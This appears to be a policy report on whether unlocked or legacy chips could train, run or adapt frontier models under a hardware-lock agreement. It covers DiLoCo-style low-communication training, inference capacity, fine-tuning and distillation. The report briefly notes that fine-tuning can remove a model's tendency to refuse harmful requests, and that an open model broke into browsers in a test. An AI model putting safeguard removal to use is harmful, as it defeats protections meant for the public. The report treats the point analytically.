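A million H100e in one building could train a frontier model. Whether the same number spread over many sites could do so depends mostly on how much data the chips have to exchange and how fast the links between them are.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

A large training run takes hundreds of thousands of steps. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model and measure the loss, a number that rises as the model gets worse at predicting each next token (a word or part of a word). They then calculate the gradient, a list of how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. A rule called the optimiser uses the gradient to update the weights.

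The simplest way to share this work is data parallelism. Each machine, or group of closely linked machines, keeps a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The machines then average their gradients so that all the copies stay identical. A gradient has one number for every weight, so for a model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each, one exchange comes to

70 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 140 GB.

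A link of 100 megabits per second carries 0.0125 GB per second, so sending this 140 GB once takes 11,200 seconds, or about three hours. Over a run of 100,000 steps, sending alone would take about 35 years. Epoch AI did a similar calculation for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, on home connections of 60 megabits per second. It got about 5,000 years, using 32-bit numbers and counting both sending and receiving.

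Data centers avoid this problem with much faster links. Even the links between servers carry tens of gigabytes per second, according to Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*. At 50 GB per second, sending 140 GB takes about three seconds, and the chips can do much of the exchange while they compute.

Ordinary training also needs every machine to keep running. Each step waits for the slowest chip, and one failure can stop the whole run. When Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta's staff could replace the faulty part and restart from a saved copy of the model. If the machines belonged to volunteers who came and went every few minutes, the run would hardly advance.

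### Linking large data centers

A company with several large sites can keep the ordinary training method and buy faster links between them. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this "distributed" training, in which one organisation coordinates chips in several places. They reserve "decentralised" for runs in which many parties contribute chips and nobody is in charge. Frontier developers already do distributed training. OpenAI used several data centers for GPT-4.5, and Google did for Gemini 1.5.

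Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical network of 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. Together the sites would draw 10 gigawatts and perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, 100 times the computation used to train Grok 4. They would exchange gradients after every step, as machines in one building do. Neighbouring sites would need a link of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable, to keep these exchanges from adding more than 5% to the training time. Even so, the fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

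Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses until they need about 10 gigawatts, because one campus is simpler to run. But its estimate should make a rival less confident that the leading state's legacy chips are too spread out to use together. Five companies own most of those chips and keep them in large data centers. Linking the data centers would require some construction and cost a small fraction of what the chips did.

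### Exchanging less often

Machines in university server rooms and gamers' homes won't get dedicated fibre, so they have to send less data to train a model together over ordinary internet connections. The best-known method for this is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023.

In DiLoCo, several sites start with the same weights, θ. Each site trains alone for a number of steps, H, on its own share of the data and ends up with slightly different weights, θₘ. The sites then send one another their total changes and take the average:

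Δ = average over all sites of (θ − θₘ).

An "outer" optimiser updates θ, using Δ in place of a gradient. It has momentum, so each update carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. This produces much better models than averaging the sites' weights. Every site then copies the new θ, and the next round begins.

The sites exchange data once every H steps instead of every step, so traffic falls by a factor of H. Epoch AI reports that in the original experiments H could be as high as 500 with only a small loss of quality. At H = 500, the time spent sending data for the 70-billion-weight model would fall from 35 years to 26 days.

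DiLoCo needs more memory than ordinary data parallelism because each site also stores the last shared weights and the outer optimiser's momentum. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) puts the increase at 66%, though a site can keep most of the extra data in its computers' ordinary memory. A more serious limit is that every site must hold the whole model, so a single gaming card cannot serve as a site for a model of this size.

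### The cost in quality

The copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging doesn't fully undo this. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion weights with one, two, four and eight copies that exchanged updates every 30 steps, then used the results to choose settings for models of 4 billion and 10 billion weights. The table shows how the final loss differed from that of ordinary data-parallel training on the same amount of text. A positive number means a worse model.

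| Weights | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

The penalty shrinks as models grow to 2.4 billion weights, and with two copies it disappears. With four copies, it seems to stop shrinking beyond that size. The published losses work out at 0.26% above ordinary training for 2.4 billion weights, 0.27% for 4 billion and 0.29% for 10 billion. This may only be because Charles and colleagues didn't tune the two largest models individually.

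They also found that DiLoCo with a single copy, which saves no communication, beat ordinary training at every size. A developer with one big data center can therefore use the outer optimiser too, and will stay slightly ahead of anyone who has to divide the work.

A 1% difference in loss sounds trivial, but loss falls so slowly with extra computation that 1% is expensive to make up. Charles and colleagues summarise their results in a formula, where N is the number of weights and M the number of copies:

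loss ≈ 19.2 × M^0.0116 / N^0.0985.

To cancel the effect of M copies, the number of weights, N, must grow by a factor of M^(0.0116/0.0985), or about M^0.12. Charles and colleagues trained on 20 tokens per weight, so the amount of text grows in proportion to N, and computation grows with the square of N. Computation therefore increases by a factor of about M^0.24, or 1.6 for eight copies.

Epoch AI estimates that training with eight copies takes 1.5 times as much computation as a centralised run, and extrapolates that 10,000 copies would take about six times as much. The formula gives about nine. Nobody has tested close to 10,000 copies, so both numbers are rough guesses. They suggest that dividing a run among a few large sites adds little computation, while dividing it among thousands of small ones wastes most of the computing power.

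### Sending less each time

DiLoCo reduces the number of exchanges but not the size of each one. Douillard and colleagues made three changes to deal with this. The sites synchronise one part of the model at a time, which spreads out the traffic. They keep training while the data travels and merge the result a few steps later. They also round each number in the update from the usual 32 bits to 4, with no visible loss of quality.

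In simulations of models with 1 billion to 100 billion weights, the combined method kept chips busy 95% of the time on links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, while ordinary training needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Even 1 gigabit per second is 17 times a typical home's upload speed. The models Douillard and colleagues actually trained had at most 4 billion weights, and they used only two copies of each.

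The three changes also seem to depend on one another, so savings measured one at a time can't simply be multiplied together. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a test in which a model with 1.5 billion weights kept training during exchanges but synchronised all its parts at once. Training became unstable and broke down within 900 steps. Training during exchanges also saved little time on slow links, because quality suffers if sites work more than about five steps ahead.

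These results weaken the case for one proposed alternative to locks, a limit on network speed. Ansari describes a limit of 1 gigabyte per second outside an authorised group of chips. This equals 8 gigabits per second, which is more than the simulated sites needed. To be effective, the limit would have to be much lower, or the authorised groups would have to be small.

Sites can reduce the data they send further by sending only the largest changes to the weights. SparseLoCo, a 2025 method, divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest changes in each. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. Sending the whole block at 32 bits per number would take 131,072 bits, about 146 times as many. Each site keeps a running record of what it left out and adds it to later updates, so it eventually sends most of the small changes.

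### Combining different chips

Standard DiLoCo makes fast sites wait for slow ones, which is a problem if the unlocked chips vary in type and age. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, removes most of the waiting. Each group of chips trains at its own pace and sends parts of its model to a central coordinator. The coordinator can proceed with an update from just one group, but it waits briefly for others if there is time. It gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. A group that fails can rejoin later.

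Google tested this on eight groups of chips, four from each of two TPU generations. The slowest group was 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added further random variation in speed. The chips did useful work 84% of the time when the coordinator waited for all eight groups, and 100% of the time with the new method. The model trained with the new method had a slightly higher average score on text tests and a slightly lower one on image tests. Without the new method's brief wait, the average score on image tests fell from 37.0 to 25.7.

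The model trained on mixed chips had only 2 billion weights. On uniform hardware, the method matched ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion. Both sizes are still far below those of frontier models, and the system relies on data-centre networks and a dependable coordinator. The owner of a large and varied stock of legacy chips can easily meet those two requirements. The paper recommends the method for getting extra computing power from older chips.

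### Splitting the model itself

Gaming cards need a different approach, because one card can't hold a large model. Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers into stages and puts each stage on a different machine. Each batch of training data passes through the stages in order, and the corrections pass back in reverse order. Each machine needs memory only for its own stage, but it has to send its intermediate results for every batch instead of saving them up for hundreds of steps.

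The results passed between stages would normally be too large to send over the internet. Agora, a system the company Pluralis Research built to pool other people's computers, constrains these results so that a much shorter list of numbers can describe them, which cuts the traffic between stages about a hundredfold. Several machines hold copies of each stage and occasionally average a small fraction of their weights in the background.

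Larger models make the traffic easier to manage. If the layers are twice as wide, the results that pass between stages double in size, but the computation inside each stage quadruples, so the machines do more computation for every byte they send. But a card's memory is fixed, so a larger model needs more stages, and each batch makes more trips across the internet, which adds delays. In Agora's public run, these delays and the speed of the cards limited the pace more than bandwidth did. Compression can't remove the delays, since signals take time to travel between cities.

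### What people have trained so far

The earliest runs were tiny. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reports that volunteers trained a language model with 72.5 million weights on consumer hardware in 2021. This took 22 days, whereas a server with eight data-centre chips would have needed more than three months. The table compares three later runs with Grok 4. The FLOP figures for the internet runs again assume six operations per weight per token.

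| Run | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Data-centre chips: up to 112 H100s |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Data-centre chips: about 135 B200s on average |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | Mostly consumer cards, from 330 contributors' machines |
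| Grok 4 (2025) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 5 × 10²⁶ | Data-centre chips |

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 using DiLoCo, with sites exchanging 8-bit updates every 100 steps. The sites trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent about 8 minutes synchronising. Epoch AI rates INTELLECT-1 as similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventional model that took about as much computation.

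A later run, Consilience, did worse. An early version of this 40-billion-weight model scored 24.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where random guessing scores 25%.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these runs. Anyone could join without approval, but each participant was expected to bring at least eight B200s, and a server with eight of them costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. At least 70 participants took part in total, and on average about 17 contributed to each update. A cryptocurrency network paid them, and a program tested their updates to weed out mistakes and cheating.

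The model's performance is decent but dated. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, just above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on almost twice as much text. It did worse than Llama 2 on several other tests, including HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage (80.6% against 84.3%). Lidin and colleagues point out that the models also differ in their data and training recipes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training over the internet.

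The paper reports that participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were busy 94.5% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds it gives, 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Even after 146-fold compression, one update for 72.7 billion weights is about 2 GB, which would take 145 seconds to upload. Downloading 19 others would take ten minutes. At those speeds, the chips would have been busy no more than two-thirds of the time, so either the real links were faster or the limits applied to each chip separately.

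Pluralis-8B is better evidence about gaming cards. It was trained on Agora for 40 days in 2026, while machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and its loss stayed close to that of a centralized run. Per unit of theoretical computing power, the network processed text 63% as fast as H100s in a data center, even though its cards were in different places.

But the network was small, with a peak of about 4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, equal to 40 H100s. That figure comes from dividing the roughly 170,000 tokens per second that Avraham and colleagues report by their 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of available computing power. Pluralis also set a minimum connection speed of 200 megabits per second after slower links failed too often in tests. That is more than three times the typical home upload speed, so most homes wouldn't qualify.

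All these runs are far smaller than frontier training runs. Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much computation as Covenant-72B and about 19,000 times as much as Pluralis-8B. About 160 H100s in one building could do as much computation as Covenant-72B took in 90 days. Even small developers train with more computation than this using conventional methods. The open-source project Marin, which has ten full-time staff, began training a model in August 2026 that activates 23 billion of its 535 billion weights for each token (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). Training it on the planned 18 trillion tokens would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

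### Whether internet training could catch up

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training at frontier scale over the internet is probably technically feasible. It estimated that stronger compression would have let INTELLECT-1's developers train a model eight times as large over the same connections. A model that size also needs eight times as much text, so training it would take 64 times as much computation. Exchanging data while the machines keep computing would allow a further fourfold increase in computation, bringing the run to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

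Gathering enough chips is the harder problem. Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts it will happen that soon, and thinks decentralised networks are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of computing power this decade.

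Its most optimistic comparison is with Bitcoin, whose miners own about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data center of about a gigawatt, which could perform a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Bitcoin pays its miners directly, and no AI network has found a comparable source of income. Kryś and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that decentralized-AI start-ups had raised about $145 million in total, enough to buy 5,800 H100s.

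Since Epoch AI collected its data, the computation used in decentralized training runs has grown more slowly than the trend in that data. Covenant-72B took eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, which came out about 15 months earlier. That is growth of roughly fivefold a year, no faster than at the frontier. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but there is no sign in them that the gap with the frontier is closing.

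Aarne and Petrie doubt that home computers will ever train a model near the state of the art, and they are right about the machines people have lent so far. The Agora and Covenant-72B teams hope that pooled computers will eventually rival the big companies. A rough calculation shows how far they have to go. If 700,000 people, about as many as joined Folding@home, each lent an average gaming card, the cards could do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days at Agora's 63% efficiency. A model of 100 billion weights needs about 200 such cards, so the cards would hold 3,500 copies of the model, and by Epoch AI's rule, using that many copies would waste four-fifths of the work. The result would equal a centralised run of about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a twentieth of Grok 4's.

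None of the technical limits is absolute, so "ever" is too strong. A network with ten times as many cards, or better ones, would get much closer to Grok 4. Frontier models would probably have advanced further by then, but an agreement that sets a fixed limit on training can't rely on that.

### What this does to rules about computing power

Many proposed rules assume that dangerous training needs a large cluster that a government can find and watch. Kryś and colleagues expect low-communication training to weaken this assumption. Rules based on a model's total training computation work best when one provider can see the whole run, but a run divided among several providers might look like many small ones. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that small sites could together exceed existing thresholds for training computation, at added cost. Barnett treats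 distributed training as one of the main threats to such thresholds and says limits on unregistered clusters may have to be tighter because of it.

Kryś and colleagues also worry that if every machine could coordinate directly with the others, a government that wanted to stop a run would have nobody to give the order to. Today's networks rely on companies that a government could pressure. Pluralis runs the service that admits machines to Agora, and Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare, a commercial storage company.

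Ansari cites a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control over computers in general. Ansari warns that if distributed training keeps improving, governments could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training runs. This seems too pessimistic, because frontier runs would still need hundreds of thousands of accelerators and the electricity to power them. The warning is more plausible for runs the size of Covenant-72B, which needed fewer than 200 chips at a time.

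Low-communication training doesn't reduce the computation a model needs, and usually increases it. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the biggest companies to stay ahead, since they can adopt any useful method themselves and have far more chips. Under an agreement on locks, whoever holds the largest stock of unlocked chips would have the same advantage. A state with 20 million H100e of legacy chips in large data centers would lose little by spreading a training run over several sites, while the owners of 20 million H100e in gaming cards could use only a small fraction of their total.

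## Running and adapting finished models on unlocked hardware

Hardware that is too weak or too scattered to train a frontier model can often still run one. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a cluster of a few GPUs can run it afterwards. An agreement that limited training could therefore still leave plenty of unlocked hardware able to run existing models and adapt them to new purposes.

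Training takes so much more hardware because a model has to process trillions of tokens within a few months. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model has a trillion weights but activates only 32 billion of them for each token. At six operations per active weight, the run took about

6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 15.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or 90 days' work for 1,000 H100s. Producing one token with the finished model takes only two operations per active weight, or 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. One H100 could do the arithmetic for several thousand tokens per second, but it doesn't have enough memory for the weights.

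### How many chips one copy needs

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and round them from the usual 16 bits to 8 or 4, which saves memory and usually makes the model only slightly worse. The model sizes in the table come from SemiAnalysis for GLM 5.3, Epoch AI for Kimi K2.6 and Nvidia for the other two. The last column assumes that each copy runs on whole servers, each with eight H100s and a total of 640 GB of memory.

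| Model | Weights | Memory at 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | H100s to hold it at 4 bits | Copies on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 744 billion | 1,488 GB | 744 GB | 372 GB | 5 | 1,250 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | 7 | 1,250 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3,200 GB | 1,600 GB | 800 GB | 10 | 625 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 | 416 |

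Twelve RTX 5090 gaming cards could just hold GLM 5.3 at 4 bits, though they would run it slowly.

Each copy can serve many users at once, because the chips can read the weights from memory once to produce the next token for all of them. Epoch AI estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 could produce about 400,000 tokens per second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. A GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so 10,000 H100e would fill 56 racks and produce about 22 million tokens per second. That is about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for the output of all Google's services. The racks could support more than 600,000 simultaneous conversations at 35 tokens per second each.

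Longer inputs reduce the output sharply. Epoch AI calculates that all the GB200s and newer GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens per second from 8,000-token inputs, but only 500 million from 128,000-token inputs. With the same 40-fold reduction, 10,000 H100e would produce about 550,000 tokens per second, enough for about 16,000 conversations at once.

### Why older chips do less than their arithmetic suggests

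Long inputs are typical of AI agents, models that carry out a task over many steps by using tools and reading the results. An agent that writes software may have to work from hundreds of pages of code and its own earlier work. To avoid processing the whole input again at every step, the chips store intermediate results for each token in a key-value (KV) cache. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) built a test from recorded coding sessions of up to a million tokens, in which chips can reuse cached results for more than 95% of the input.

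Older chips have less memory to spare for the cache. By Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6 needs about 280 MB of cache for 8,000 tokens, so it needs about 4.5 GB for 128,000. A server with eight H100s has 140 GB left after loading the weights, enough for 31 sessions of that length, or about 4 per chip. A GB200 rack has 13.4 TB of memory and needs only one copy of the weights, so it has room for nearly 2,900 sessions, or 40 per chip. The newer chip can hold ten times as many sessions as an H100, though it does only 2.5 times as much arithmetic.

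A group of 72 chips can share one copy of the weights only because fast links let them work almost as a single machine. H100s usually have such links only within groups of eight.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and the links between chips. On this index, a GB300 equals about 25 H100s for agent work, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), although it has only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100. The links explain part of the difference, since the same silicon has about 1.9 times as much capacity per chip in groups of 72 as in groups of eight.

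Direct tests also support this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis replays recorded coding sessions on a system and counts how many agents it can support at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. At those rates, 10,000 H100e of GB300s could support about 230,000 agents, compared with only 14,000 for 10,000 H100e of H200s.

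The gap seems to widen with the size of the model. Nvidia claims that GB300s do up to 15 times as much work per megawatt as H200s when running DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as much with the larger Kimi K3. These are a seller's best cases, but larger weights do leave less room in memory for the cache. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) points out that agents' needs for arithmetic and memory vary widely, so no single conversion rate will fit every job.

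In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li applies the index to chip sales. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity grew faster largely because newer chips have better memory and links. If both rates continued, legacy chips would provide 22% of the world's agent capacity one year after locks began and 1% after three years. Their share of computing capacity after one year would be 38%. Epoch AI expects the 4.6-fold pace to slow.

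But the legacy stock already includes many of the better chips. Epoch AI counts 1.5 million GB300s sold by the end of 2025. At the rate in Artificial Analysis's test, those chips could support about 86 million agents at once.

Owners can also make up for some of the missing memory with ordinary storage. Nexithon Technologies describes an experiment in which the companies WEKA and Nebius ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on a server with eight B300 chips. Moving part of the cache to shared solid-state drives let the server produce 3.7 times as many tokens per hour. The same method should help older chips, which run out of memory sooner than the recent B300.

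### What one gaming card can run

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on a single gaming card with the best models of any kind. It assumed 4-bit weights and room for 8,000 tokens of text, which limits an RTX 4090 to about 28 billion weights and an RTX 5090 to about 40 billion. It then fitted a trend line to each group's scores and measured the average delay between the lines:

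| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a composite that includes the two above) | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences between answers) | 12.4 months |

For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-weight model from the Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier. The best frontier model that July, Grok 4, scored 87%.

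Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. LM Arena, the only measure based on users' judgment, also shows the longest lag. The comparison is also weak evidence about long tasks. Some reasoning models generate 20,000 tokens before they answer, and Epoch AI calculates that the cache for this many tokens would need 15 gibibytes instead of about 6.6. On an RTX 5090, this would reduce the largest possible model from about 40 billion weights to 25 billion. A card that can hold a model for one user also can't support thousands of agents at once, as a data center can.

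More recent evidence mostly concerns open-weight models that are too large for one card. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best of them, GLM 5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. Ahmad Osman, a developer who runs models on his own hardware, has predicted that a model running on a single RTX 5090 will match the somewhat older GLM 5.2 in late 2027, according to AI Engineer (2026). He calls this conservative, but it would still put models that run on one card at least a year and a half behind the best open models, and perhaps two years behind the best closed ones.

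That is one developer's forecast, so it doesn't show that the lag of 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI reported has grown. But the 2025 figure needs updating, because frontier models now do much more of their work as agents, and a single card is weakest at that kind of work.

### Adapting a model

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anyone who has the weights can skip this stage and change the model's behaviour with further training.

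The simplest way to adapt a finished model is fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of examples of the desired behaviour. It can teach a model a company's style or a specialised skill. It can also remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, so a developer's safeguards may not last once the weights are public.

Fine-tuning every weight needs as much memory as ordinary training. A common shortcut, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If W is a table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the adapted table is

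W + B × A,

where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. W has 16.8 million numbers, but B and A together have only 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) combined this shortcut with 4-bit weights in *QLoRA*. They fine-tuned a model with 33 billion weights on one gaming-class card with 24 GB of memory in less than 12 hours.

Distillation is training a model, usually a small one, on the outputs of a larger one. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model, to train Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In Epoch AI's data, the distilled model scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 47% for Alibaba's own version.

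Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) got a similar improvement in *s1* from just 1,000 examples written by a Google model. Their model, also based on Qwen2.5-32B, scored 59.6% after less than half an hour of training on 16 H100s. The examples probably taught the model to reason at length with knowledge it already had, since there were too few to teach it much science. Distillation therefore depends heavily on a good starting model.

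Distillation requires only the larger model's answers, which companies sell, and not its weights. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If each exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, the total would be about 0.5% of the amount of text used to pre-train Kimi K2.

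In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. This usually takes more computation than the other methods because the model has to write so many attempts. DeepSeek reported that training R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours on H800s, starting from a model whose pre-training took 2.66 million. Repeating the R1 training on 68 H800s would take about 90 days.

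| Model | Method | Further training as a share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| s1-32B (2025) | Fine-tuning on 1,000 distilled examples | 0.0003% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen2.5-32B (2025) | Distillation from 800,000 examples | About 0.04% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Mainly reinforcement learning | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Mainly reinforcement learning | More than 10% |
| Composer 2 (2026) | More pre-training, then reinforcement learning | About 300% |

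The first two shares are calculations based on the 18 trillion tokens that Alibaba used to pre-train Qwen2.5. The second also assumes that each example had 5,000 tokens and that DeepSeek trained on the set twice. Neither includes the computing power used to build the model that wrote the examples.

Adapting a finished model can take a lot of computation. The American company Cursor built its programming model, Composer 2, from the open-weight Kimi K2.5, and an executive said that only about a quarter of the computation in the final model came from that base. A small amount of further training can improve a model a good deal, but developers who want to compete at the frontier are using far more.

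Reinforcement learning also suits scattered hardware better than pre-training. The machines that generate attempts at problems only need to receive updated weights occasionally and send back text, which is tiny compared with a gradient. In 2025 Prime Intellect used volunteers' machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. INTELLECT-2 started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, a strong reasoning model, and improved on it only slightly.

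Further training is a problem for rules that cap the computation used to train a model. A downloaded model has already had perhaps 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training that no flexHEG recorded. If a cap ignored this earlier training, developers could keep building on public models in small steps. Regulators could instead assign each known open-weight model an estimate of its past training computation, though this would work only on locked chips.

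### If strong weights are already public

Hardware locks introduced after a powerful model is released can't undo the release. Anyone who downloaded Kimi K2.6 could run it on eight H100s, and an agreement that monitored only clusters larger than 16 H100s would not cover a cluster that small. Barnett therefore considers it much easier to prevent a dangerous model from being trained than to contain it afterwards. Containing it would require controlling even small clusters, then either monitoring them for forbidden uses or checking that they ran only approved models.

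Public models already have some dangerous abilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in a controlled test GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. Locks introduced now would not stop people who already have unlocked hardware from using this model, but they could still make it harder to train a stronger one.

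If the strongest weights were still secret when locks took effect, criminals and most governments would have to steal them or train their own models. Locks would then be much more useful, because the unlocked hardware in gamers' homes and small companies would have only weaker models to run. Open-weight models are six or seven months behind closed ones in some areas, so today's closed capabilities could be public if locks were delayed by even a year. To prevent this, a government would have to restrict the release of weights before the locks were ready.

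Secrecy would do much less to reassure a rival of the leading state, because the leading state's companies already have the weights of their own closed models. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models fit on an ordinary hard drive, at about a terabyte, and that training leaves many copies on different machines. Even if a state deleted every copy, it would have no known way to prove this to another state. The rival would have to assume that the leading state could still run any model its companies had ever trained, on as many unlocked chips as it had kept.

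## How better algorithms increase what a fixed stock can do

A fixed stock of chips that is too small to train a particular model today may be able to train an equally capable one in a few years. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation, and many of their methods work on old hardware. The algorithmic efficiency gain is the factor by which better methods, including better training data, reduce the computation needed for a fixed level of capability. If a model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train last year and an equally capable one takes 2.5 × 10²⁵ this year, the gain is fourfold.

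Existing estimates of the yearly gain from better algorithms differ by an order of magnitude (Tadepalli, 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Under an agreement on locks, unlocked hardware could catch up in about a year or take four or more, depending on which estimate is right.

### How researchers measure the gain

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to rerun old methods and compare them with new ones. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes how Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 for image recognition. They rebuilt 15 well-known models and found that matching AlexNet, the best system of 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Measured progress looks slow if the target is easy, because old methods can reach it with a little more computation, and enormous if the target is hard, because they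 may need an almost unlimited amount.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, did something similar for language models. They took a published model design and a public dataset from each period between 2019 and 2025, trained models using the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Better data cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The newest design and data together cut it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year, well below the 44 that comes from multiplying the two separate gains. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 can do in about seven hours.

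Re-running old methods at frontier scale would be very expensive, so most researchers use records of models that developers have already trained. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a standard formula for how loss falls as the number of weights, N, and the number of training tokens, D, increase. They then let each weight and each token become more valuable over time:

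loss = A / (N × e^(pt))^α + B / (D × e^(qt))^β.

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and the other letters are constants the researchers estimated from the data. Training computation is proportional to N × D, so the yearly efficiency gain is e^(p + q). Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7-fold a year, usually rounded to 3. Their 95% interval for the halving time was about 5 to 14 months.

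This is the best-known estimate, but it is now mainly of historical interest. It covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses a 2024 study for its figure of 2- to 6-fold a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to cover newer models. Benchmarks soon become too easy to separate the best models, so they combined results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. They then assumed that

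capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b,

where b measures the quality of a developer's methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in one generation share the same methods. If b rises by Δb, the same capability needs e^(Δb/k) times less computation. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168, so the yearly gain was

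e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

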